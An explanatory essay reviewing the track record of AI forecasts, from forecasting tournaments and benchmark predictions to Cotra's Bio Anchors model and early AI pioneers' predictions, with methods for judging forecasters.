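The head of one humanoid robot company has forecast that 10% of American households will have a humanoid by 2030, which would mean about 13 million robots. A company that Brooks co-founded took more than twenty years to put 55 million cleaning robots into homes worldwide, and those robots are much cheaper and simpler than humanoids.

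### Physical action, costly errors and adoption

Forecasters who predicted change too early seem to have made similar mistakes in all three fields. They underestimated how hard it is to act in the physical world, how few errors people will tolerate when lives are at risk, and how long customers and institutions take to adopt a new machine.

But physical action can't be the whole explanation, because a program that reads scans doesn't move anything. Robots can also succeed in controlled surroundings. Brooks's current company has robots in factories and warehouses across North America, and he says they work without remote operators.

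The other two factors also have exceptions. Errors in legal documents can do serious harm, yet lawyers quickly began to use chatbots, and some have submitted briefs that cited invented cases. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket is an even better counterexample, though it is not an AI system. It is a physical machine that needed customers and whose failures are very expensive, but its cumulative launches rose from 46 to 582 in eight years, which Brooks had not foreseen. SpaceX was its own customer for about half the launches, so it did not have to wait for others to adopt the rocket. It could also practise landings, without risking a passenger, on boosters that would otherwise have been thrown away.

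A better explanation is that technology moves slowly from demonstration to service when its errors hurt people who had no chance to catch them. A pedestrian can't check a car's decision the way a lawyer can check a brief before filing it. This explanation also fits the Swedish trial, where hospitals could use an imperfect program because radiologists still read every scan. If it is right, humanoid robots should spread in fenced-off parts of factories well before they look after children or elderly people at home.

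## AI forecasts made since 2019 and their scores

The executives who promised driverless cars had products to sell, and nobody had agreed in advance how to judge their promises. Since 2019 several organisations have asked people for AI forecasts with stated probabilities, exact rules for judging the outcome and sometimes prize money. These forecasters have usually underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, sometimes by a wide margin, but they have often expected too much on other kinds of question.

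### Too low on benchmarks, too high on papers

In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus to run a tournament of 111 AI questions. The questions had time horizons of six months to more than six years, and 69 had resolved by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) tested whether the combined forecasts were biased in one direction.

Forecasters typically predicted a number, such as the best score on a benchmark, by assigning probabilities to its possible values. Prieto worked out where the true value fell in that distribution. If forecasters had given a 90% chance to scores below the actual one, the result was at their 90th percentile. If the forecasts were unbiased, the results should be spread evenly between the 0th and 100th percentiles. A cluster near the top would mean that progress had been faster than expected.

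Across all the questions, the results were scattered evenly only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, though that could be chance.

The overestimates are less informative about AI than the benchmark result is. The computing questions used a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in any six months depends on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

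The forecasts were not very accurate either. Metaculus used a logarithmic score that gives zero to a forecast spreading probability evenly over the whole range. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site, and about 30% scored no better than the even spread. Forecasts about two years ahead scored no worse than those less than a year ahead. Prieto cautioned that nobody else had thoroughly checked his analysis.

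### A mathematics test that jumped in a day

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, ran a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind to forecast AI performance on four benchmarks. Two of them, MATH and MMLU, became well known. MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level.

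| Test | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score, June 2022 | Best score, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 67.5% | 86.4% |

Forecasters thought a MATH score above 20% was extremely unlikely, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog by Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper. They did not expect a score of 52% until June 2025.

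The size of the forecasters' error on MATH depended on the chance timing of one result. Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. If Google had published it a day later, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. But they had also forecast 21% for June 2023, when the actual figure was 69.6%, so they badly underestimated the trend either way.

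On the other two benchmarks, programs did slightly better than expected at recognising actions in video and slightly worse than expected at classifying pictures altered to fool them.

Some of the error might be due to low effort, since the prizes came to only about $20 per person per question, or to the website, which limited how much uncertainty people could express. Steinhardt therefore also paid about $2,500 for a MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record. Samotsvety also expected slower progress. Minerva's 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

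Steinhardt had thought the original MATH forecasts too bold, so in July 2022 he registered his own forecasts for the following year. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that the results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. Hypermind's participants again forecast much too low a score on MMLU. Their July 2022 median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74%.

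Steinhardt also checked his reasoning and found that he had listed most of the changes that raised the MATH score, but had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. Two good forecasts are limited evidence, but they suggest that machine-learning researchers can forecast better when they write down numbers than in casual conversation, where he had found them even more pessimistic than the Hypermind forecasters.

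### Experts against superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared subject experts with superforecasters, people whose past forecasts were unusually accurate, on a larger set of questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines superforecasters as people who ranked in the top 2% in a year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, or who did very well on a public forecasting site.

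Between June and October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to four AI results that occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
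|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups did better than the averages suggest. If the first three figures are the chances of a score at least as high as the actual one, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 50% on such questions, because results should fall above and below the middle of the forecast equally often. On those three tests the experts averaged 30% and the superforecasters 12%, so the experts were moderately too cautious and the superforecasters much too cautious.

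The forecasts for the olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school mathematicians, were further off. They concerned a single yes-or-no event, to which the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. It happened, so their Brier scores are 0.95 and 0.84.

The superforecasters underestimated progress partly because they had missed a recent result. Steinhardt reports that in the first round they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, because they had not accounted for Minerva, which had just reached 50%. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament, but not enough.

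Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. This seems to be because the experts expected faster technical change than the superforecasters on both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

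Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Those rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

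*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more worried than the superforecasters, particularly about AI, and that four months of argument hardly changed either group's views. The organisers had hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose views on long-term risk deserved more trust. But the correlation between that accuracy and estimates of each long-term risk was close to zero, so the most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. With 38 questions, few of them about AI, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship.

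One tournament forecast for 2030 already looks wrong. Both groups expected that year's most expensive training run to cost about $100–180 million. In 2023, Cotra and Piper called this a massive underestimate and thought the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, that much computation would cost almost $700 million. The $2 price is an assumption, but it would have to be about $0.50 for the run to cost $180 million.

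### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest collected one-year forecasts from 421 people, and Epoch AI reviewed the results. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, so the group was unusually optimistic about the speed of AI progress, though many worried about its consequences.

| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
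| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer-security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
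| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark where the result fell below the median forecast. Some respondents had reasoned that companies were working especially hard on that test and that scores usually climb quickly once they pass the middle of the range. The 88% forecast was slightly higher than the share of problems that at least one of the models Epoch had tried could solve.

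The FrontierMath forecast was almost perfect, partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had raised the record score from 2% to about 25%. Forecasters underestimated progress before the announcement, when their median was about 30% too low, and overreacted slightly afterwards, when it was about 10% too high.

The respondents' largest error was underestimating revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date because the OpenAI part dated from August 2024. Epoch put the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Even if respondents had started from that figure and assumed that revenue would triple, the high end of what many had in mind, they would have predicted only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew almost fivefold. By contrast, they expected public concern about technology to grow much more than it did.

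Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the result, which is reasonably good calibration, but only 58% did for revenue.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% each time. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

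Epoch found no significant difference in how accurately people forecast benchmark scores between those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later. People who agree about next year's test scores can still disagree about how much those scores matter. Epoch's result fits the tournament's finding about long-term risk.

### A panel and its wording

The Forecasting Research Institute has followed a broader group since 2025. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes highly cited AI scientists, economists, staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists, and also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. This is the panel whose experts gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050.

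One early question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and led to a long dispute. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious. In that scenario, AI could do about half of freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher. Respondents had no separate option for a world in which AI barely improved. One of the panel report's authors replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

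A second objection was that the institute at first reported the average answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. The panel had asked what percentage of its members would choose each scenario in 2030.

Suppose a respondent is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" in 2030 and most will choose "moderate". He answers 23%, although he sees no chance that "rapid" will win. Another respondent thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will. If she reports her average expectation, she also answers 23%. The institute accepted the criticism and in December 2025 changed the report to describe the figures as expected shares of panellists. The critics were right, and the original figures should not be quoted as probabilities.

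The panel's questions about benchmarks avoid this problem, and its forecasts on them again look cautious. One was about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming-contest problems. The median forecasts were low, though the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a best score of at least 60% by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) warned that recent results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In another 2026 survey, the panel forecast METR's time horizon, but that forecast may be hard to score because METR's current tasks cannot reliably measure the longest horizons.

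Superforecasters expected faster AI progress than the other groups on one subject, forecasting itself. Their median forecast was that AI would beat ForecastBench's superforecaster standard by 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2033 for the public. The institute summarised this as AI surpassing top human forecasters, a description that Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputed. Good Judgment has an interest in the question because it runs the superforecaster pool, but the benchmark's standard is a fixed set of human forecasts from 2024, and beating it would not prove that AI was better than the best forecasters at everything they do.

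### Where Cotra's 2020 model went wrong

A forecast of human-level AI may be impossible to score for decades, but its assumptions can be tested much sooner. In 2020 Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a model known as Bio Anchors. She used comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much training compute human-level AI would need, and then estimated when developers would have that much. She multiplied the growth in computing power by the growth in algorithmic efficiency to get growth in "effective compute". Her dates centred on the 2050s.

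Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, on Astral Codex Ten, uses an analysis by John Crox to compare Cotra's assumptions with Epoch's later estimates. The table gives each quantity's yearly growth factor. Cotra's figure for computing power follows from her other two figures.

| | Cotra's assumption | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for the largest training runs | 2.8 | 3.6 |
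| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Cotra was close on how fast companies would increase spending and how fast hardware would get cheaper. She didn't account for longer training runs, which helps explain the remaining gap between the computing power she forecast and the amount developers used. She assumed that algorithms would improve far more slowly than they did.

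Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, so one can divide the total error between them:

log(10.7 ÷ 3.6) ≈ log(3.6 ÷ 2.8) + log(3.0 ÷ 1.3)

About a quarter of the error came from computing power and three quarters from algorithms.

Correcting these growth rates can change the forecast date a lot. Suppose human-level AI needs 10¹² times as much effective compute as was available in 2020, and effective compute grows at a constant rate. Reaching that level takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold a year, and about 12 at 10.7-fold, the rate with both corrections. Correcting only the algorithm figure gives 13 years, and correcting only computing power gives 18. The corrections shorten the wait by nine and four years separately but by only ten together, because faster growth in one factor leaves less time for the other to have an effect. Cotra's actual model was more complicated, with several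 possible targets, and gave later dates than this example.

Her figure for algorithms came mainly from Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months, a factor of about 1.7 a year. She reduced that factor because researchers had been working directly on that one narrow test, and she expected slower gains on something as broad as human-level AI. The adjustment accounts for about 30% of her error on algorithms. The rest came from the finding itself, because efficiency improves much more slowly on easy tasks than at the frontier. The later estimate is uncertain too, but even the slow end of the range for language models, a halving every 14 months, gives a factor of 1.8 a year.

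Cotra had written that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed this weakness at the time, and Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety group Apollo Research later criticised her for entering such quantities as fixed values rather than ranges. A range for algorithmic progress would have given earlier dates more probability. With a fixed value, the model gave less than a 10% chance of human-level AI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect.

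The model's growth assumption was wrong, but its date could still prove right, because human-level AI has not arrived and nobody knows how much effective compute it needs. Alexander's claim that the date is twenty years too late therefore goes further than the evidence. Attributing parts of an error to separate assumptions also takes for granted that a forecaster chose each figure independently. Someone who had settled on a reasonable-sounding answer might have offset a higher figure for algorithms by raising the compute requirement.

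In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to 2040. Despite her mistake about algorithms in 2020, she later forecast well, placing third among the 421 people in the 2025 survey.

### Have the errors become smaller?

One way to score a benchmark forecast is to divide the actual improvement by the improvement forecasters expected. A result of 1 means the forecast was right, and 2 means progress was twice as large as expected.

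| Forecast about a year ahead | Actual gain ÷ expected gain |
|---|---|
| MATH, from 2021 | 7.5 |
| MMLU, from 2021 | 1.8 |
| Cybench, from late 2024 | 1.7 |
| OSWorld, from late 2024 | 1.4 |
| RE-Bench, from late 2024 | 1.1 |
| FrontierMath, from late 2024 | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, from late 2024 | 0.8 |

The later errors are smaller and no longer all in the same direction. But the tests and the forecasters had both changed, so the comparison cannot show that the same people learned from their mistakes. A group in which half expected HLMI by 2030 was also less likely to underestimate the pace of progress. The broader expert panel still seems to underestimate it, which suggests that the improvement depends heavily on who is asked.

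Outside benchmarks, forecasters have erred in both directions. They underestimated AI revenue in 2025 by almost half and, if the rough figure for Grok 4 is right, the cost of training by more. They overestimated the number of research papers and the level of public concern. There is no sign yet that these errors are shrinking, because few organisations have asked the same question twice.

Forecasts several years ahead have had less time to improve. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance to the olympiad result that came three years later, although the top score on the MATH benchmark had jumped to 50% in a day that June. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on questions six to 24 months ahead, with separate records for researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. If the same people took part each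 time, it would be possible to tell whether better scores came from learning or from easier questions.

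## How much weight an old forecast deserves

The best-known study of expert forecasters concerns politics rather than AI. From the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected specialists' forecasts of events such as changes of leader and swings in economic growth, most of them one to five years away. The experts struggled to beat specialists from other fields or a rule that simply extended past frequencies, and their accuracy fell as events became more distant. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) reject reviewers' frequent claim that the experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, since the study did not show that they were no better than chance.

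The 2023 paper scores forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would become nuclear powers, but not at predicting which borders would change. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* reports that the experts' Brier score at 25 years was 0.07. A score this good is weak evidence of skill here, because the researchers had deliberately chosen things that seldom change. If 8% of the cases changed, someone who said 8% every time would also have scored 0.07. The samples were also small.

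Most old forecasts are much harder to score. Luke Muehlhauser, who had looked into the Dartmouth poll, searched for collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, he concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can easily be checked against the true figure of about 370, but it is unclear whether a chess computer would fulfil a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple prediction rule to compare their forecasts with. As far as he could tell, the organisers of even the most prominent forecasting exercises never checked how accurate the forecasts were.

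### A habit of saying twenty years

Forecasts of human-level AI tend to name a year. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 forecasts made since 1950. Just over a third put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the forecast. They also tested a cynical theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 forecasts gave a date within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan, which lends the theory little support.

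Their most damaging finding was that experts and non-experts predicted alike, but it came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column they used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Kurzweil, Moravec and Brooks each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake, and Armstrong regrouped the data:

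| Who made the forecast | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ a good deal, though some of these percentages come from very small samples. Armstrong and Sotala also found that the 15 forecasts that had already failed looked much like the rest. This is weaker evidence against the rest than it seems, because only forecasts of AI within a fairly short time could have failed by 2012.

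### Six questions to ask

An old forecast is easier to judge once we know what the forecaster claimed. Herbert Simon's most quoted forecast, from 1960, is that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original text of many early forecasts, found that Simon went on to describe the jobs people would keep because they had the advantage in them. These were rough physical work, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. But Simon was explaining who would do each job more cheaply, and he still thought machines would be technically able to do all of them. He was wrong about what machines would be able to do, and the context mainly shows that he did not expect mass unemployment.

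A forecast should also give a probability, or at least a range narrow enough to be proved wrong. John McCarthy said in 1977 that human-level AI would take "five to 500 years", which almost nothing could contradict. In 1959, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed more precisely that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if it came within a century, which he thought more likely than not. His range ran from about 1972 to 1989. He did not say how confident he was in it, but it was narrow enough for us to tell that he was wrong.

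The forecaster's reasons deserve a separate check, as the case of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus shows. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) argued that programs left out three things people do when they think: they stay dimly aware of things they are not attending to, tell the essential from the accidental, and tolerate ambiguity. He thought programmers could automate two of four kinds of intelligent activity because those two did not need these abilities. Progress on the other two would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", for which the brain was the only model.

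Dreyfus was largely right about symbolic AI. Programs built from explicit rules struggled with ambiguity and context, and AI researchers took years to accept how serious the problem was. Dreyfus's report impressed Muehlhauser, who had expected a weak critique from a philosopher trained on Heidegger. AI researchers mostly ignored it, though Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert drafted a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with a section on whether Simon had hidden unexpected difficulties.

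Dreyfus's remedy, a new kind of computer, has held up less well, since language models handle ambiguous sentences on digital chips. Muehlhauser points out that by "digital computer" Dreyfus often meant one programmed in the symbolic style, and on that reading he was closer to the truth. Still, although Dreyfus was right to doubt the methods of the day, someone who trusted him completely in 1965 would have wrongly given up on digital computers.

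It also matters whose forecasts get counted. Muehlhauser sorted 65 published forecasts of human-level AI and found that 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists who knew each other from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Optimists are more likely to enter the field, and early dates are more likely to get into print. AI Impacts guessed in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) that the first effect makes the median forecast about two decades too early, and the second makes it less than one decade too early. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". He gave no date, so a list of dated forecasts would leave him out.

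People often remember a forecast because it makes a good story. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away. Writers on AI hype still repeat the line, but Minsky denied saying it. The article's author also made other serious errors, calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and claiming that the robot Shakey could roam the moon for months, when it could barely get along a straight corridor. None of this proves the quotation false, but Minsky's own 1967 forecast of success within a generation is much better evidence of his optimism.

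Finally, a reader should check whether the forecaster changed his mind. In 1962 Good guessed that machines would take over scientific research in 1978. By 1970 he had changed the date to 1994, give or take ten years, a delay of sixteen years after only eight had passed. He was at least responding to events, but the second date deserved little more trust than the first unless he had also found the flaw in his reasoning. The blogger Dan Luu reviewed the records of well-known futurists and found that the accurate ones knew their subjects deeply and tended to learn from past errors, while the inaccurate ones applied one big idea to everything and advertised a few successes.

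### How much one surprise should change

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average chance of 9.7% to four AI results that later occurred, and experts gave them 24.6%. To see what such a difference is worth, treat the two figures as two people's forecasts of a single event, and suppose that a reader trusted both people equally beforehand. Once the event has happened, Bayes' rule gives the second person a weight of

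0.5 × 0.246 ÷ (0.5 × 0.246 + 0.5 × 0.097) ≈ 0.72

Equal trust has become 28 to 72. This is a real change, but the first forecaster keeps more than a quarter of the weight.

If the event had not happened, the evidence would have favoured the first forecaster by 90.3 to 75.4, or about 1.2 to 1. About five such non-events would therefore cancel one success. A list of surprising AI results that came true leaves out the non-events, so it makes the bolder forecaster look better than she was.

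Suppose the two forecasters gave each of ten benchmarks a 9.7% and a 24.6% chance, respectively, of reaching a certain level, and all ten reach it. If the results were independent, they would favour the second forecaster by about 11,000 to 1. But benchmark scores often rise together because of one change in how developers train models. Suppose the results depend on whether a new training method works. Each benchmark has a 90% chance of reaching its level if the method works and a 2% chance if it doesn't. Both forecasters accept these figures and disagree only about how likely the method is to work. Their forecasts of 9.7% and 24.6% then imply that they gave the method chances of about 8.8% and 25.7%.

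The second forecaster's weight is 72% after one benchmark result, as before, and 75% after all ten. The ten results leave almost no doubt that the method worked, but its success is a single event, which can favour her by at most 25.7 to 8.8. The real situation lies between these extremes, since no single method explains every gain of the past decade. However, reasoning models did raise scores in mathematics and programming at about the same time, so a forecaster who missed one of those gains would probably have missed the others too. We would learn more about her judgement from good forecasts on questions with unrelated causes.

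### "Experts were too slow, so move every date earlier"

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress on benchmarks and should correct for it. Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, makes the best case for going further and trusting those who expected rapid change. As a journalist in 2015, he wrote that worry about AI was diverting a charitable movement from the world's poorest people. He reasoned that if AI were so important, computer scientists and financial institutions would already be preparing for it. He now thinks he was wrong, because most of those scientists and institutions did not foresee how far deep learning would go.

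Matthews also points to short-term forecasts by people in the community he had doubted. Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford predicted the events of 2025 very well, except for AI companies' revenue, which they greatly underestimated. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and Matthews says spending is on track for $650–700 billion.

However, Matthews picked out people who had become successful or had forecast well, which makes the whole community look better than a full list would. He acknowledges that the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, had a poor record. He also works for the organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has long funded work on AI risk. He does not recommend moving every date. He is still extremely sceptical of forecasts of 30% annual economic growth, but he now listens to the argument.

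Forecasts about driverless cars, radiologists and household robots mostly gave dates that were too early, so a rule that moved every date earlier would have made them worse. Fast progress on benchmarks also doesn't show how much work remains. A forecaster can underestimate both the speed of progress and the amount of work left, and the two errors may roughly cancel out.

### "AI has always been overhyped, so move every date later"

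Melanie Mitchell, who had also answered Hanson's survey, argues in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that the cycle of hype and AI winter keeps repeating partly because researchers understand too little about intelligence itself. She identifies four fallacies that make them overconfident. If researchers are still making those mistakes, we have good reason to expect progress to take longer than they predict.

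Her strongest examples come from the founders of the field. Simon's 1957 forecast of a computer chess champion was thirty years too early. In 1961 Minsky, then 33, said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and he died in 2016 without seeing it. According to Moravec, McCarthy started Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Part of their optimism came from a belief that Muehlhauser attributes to some early researchers, that whoever understood great chess playing would understand the core of human thought. Deep Blue, which eventually won at chess, could do nothing else.

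The word "always" is the weak part of the slogan, because Muehlhauser found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts discussed it as a medium-term prospect for some time afterwards. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems that firms could sell. Senior researchers worried about that boom, and in 1984 they coined the term "AI winter" to warn colleagues against overselling.

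Even in the early years, many people doubted the optimistic forecasts. Fewer than a third of the computer scientists in Michie's 1972 survey expected human-level machines within twenty years. At a panel in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that a properly programmed IBM 704 could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who said he was no expert on computers, replied, "How long do we have to wait?" Muehlhauser guesses that after more than 40 hours of study he would have sided with Shannon and Pierce, but that after fewer than 15, spent mostly talking to optimists, he might have believed Simon and Minsky. He admits he can't be sure, and such a guess is easier to make in hindsight.

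Mitchell's own examples have progressed at different rates. In April 2021 she listed self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as long-promised technologies that had proved much harder than many people expected. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later, and driverless taxis have since spread to many cities, but housekeeping robots are still slow and unreliable. Anyone who read her list and pushed back their forecasts for all three by another twenty years would have been badly wrong about conversation.

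Both slogans rely on selected failures, which don't show how often such forecasts fail. Technology enthusiasts like to recall that the New York Times mocked the idea of rockets working in space, then printed a retraction in 1969 when astronauts were on their way to the moon. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) counters such stories with failed promises, including self-driving cars in 1958 and again in 2016.

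Levermore's analysis of the 2016 survey is a fairer test because it covers every milestone on a list drawn up in advance. Moving all the dates earlier or later made the forecasts worse, so the analysis supports neither slogan. The errors depended more on the kind of task, so forecasters should correct for that and widen their range where the direction of the error is unclear. Armstrong and Sotala likewise recommended much more uncertainty about any date for human-level AI. For instance, one might keep a forecast of 20 years but take seriously anything from 10 to 40, rather than move the forecast to 15 or 30.

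### From next year's benchmarks to distant dates

A good record on short-range forecasts is some evidence of skill on longer-range ones about the same subject. In the nuclear and border forecasts, accuracy fell faster as the forecasts looked further ahead on the subject where experts had no advantage to begin with. But this evidence covers only two subjects, and in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on near-term questions was almost uncorrelated with views on long-term risk.

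The link is probably weak. Armstrong and Sotala summarise research showing that experts do best on repetitive tasks where they soon find out whether they were right. Forecasting next year's benchmark scores fits this description, but nobody has ever had feedback on a forecast of when human-level AI would arrive. Sempere, of the Samotsvety forecasting group, adds that short-range questions may teach bad habits. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is a useful rule for the next six months, but may be a poor one for the next twenty years.

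He gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening in any year. One forecaster says 2% every year and another says 0%. There is an 82% chance that nothing happens in the first ten years, and the second forecaster would then have the better record even though the first was right about the risk. Their Brier scores would barely differ even over centuries, because the expected scores are 0.0196 for the first and 0.0200 for the second. A short record is therefore very weak evidence of who is better at forecasting rare and drastic changes.

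Near-term results are more useful for judging a long-range forecast when they test the reasons behind it, as measurements of algorithmic efficiency did for Cotra's 2020 model. A correct guess about next year's score on a programming test is much less relevant to such a forecast.

Readers can also check straight away whether a forecaster's probabilities fit together. If an event has the same chance *p* in every period, and the periods are independent, its chance of happening at least once in *T* periods is

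1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*

A 1% chance each year becomes 63.4% over a century, but Tetlock and his co-authors note that people tend to underestimate how quickly such risks add up. Suppose someone gives human-level AI a 10% chance in the next five years but only 15% in the next 25. At a constant rate, the 25-year chance would be 41%, so she must believe that the yearly chance drops sharply after the first five years. She might, for example, expect investment to collapse if AI has not arrived by then. If she has no such reason, we can tell now that at least one of her two numbers is wrong.
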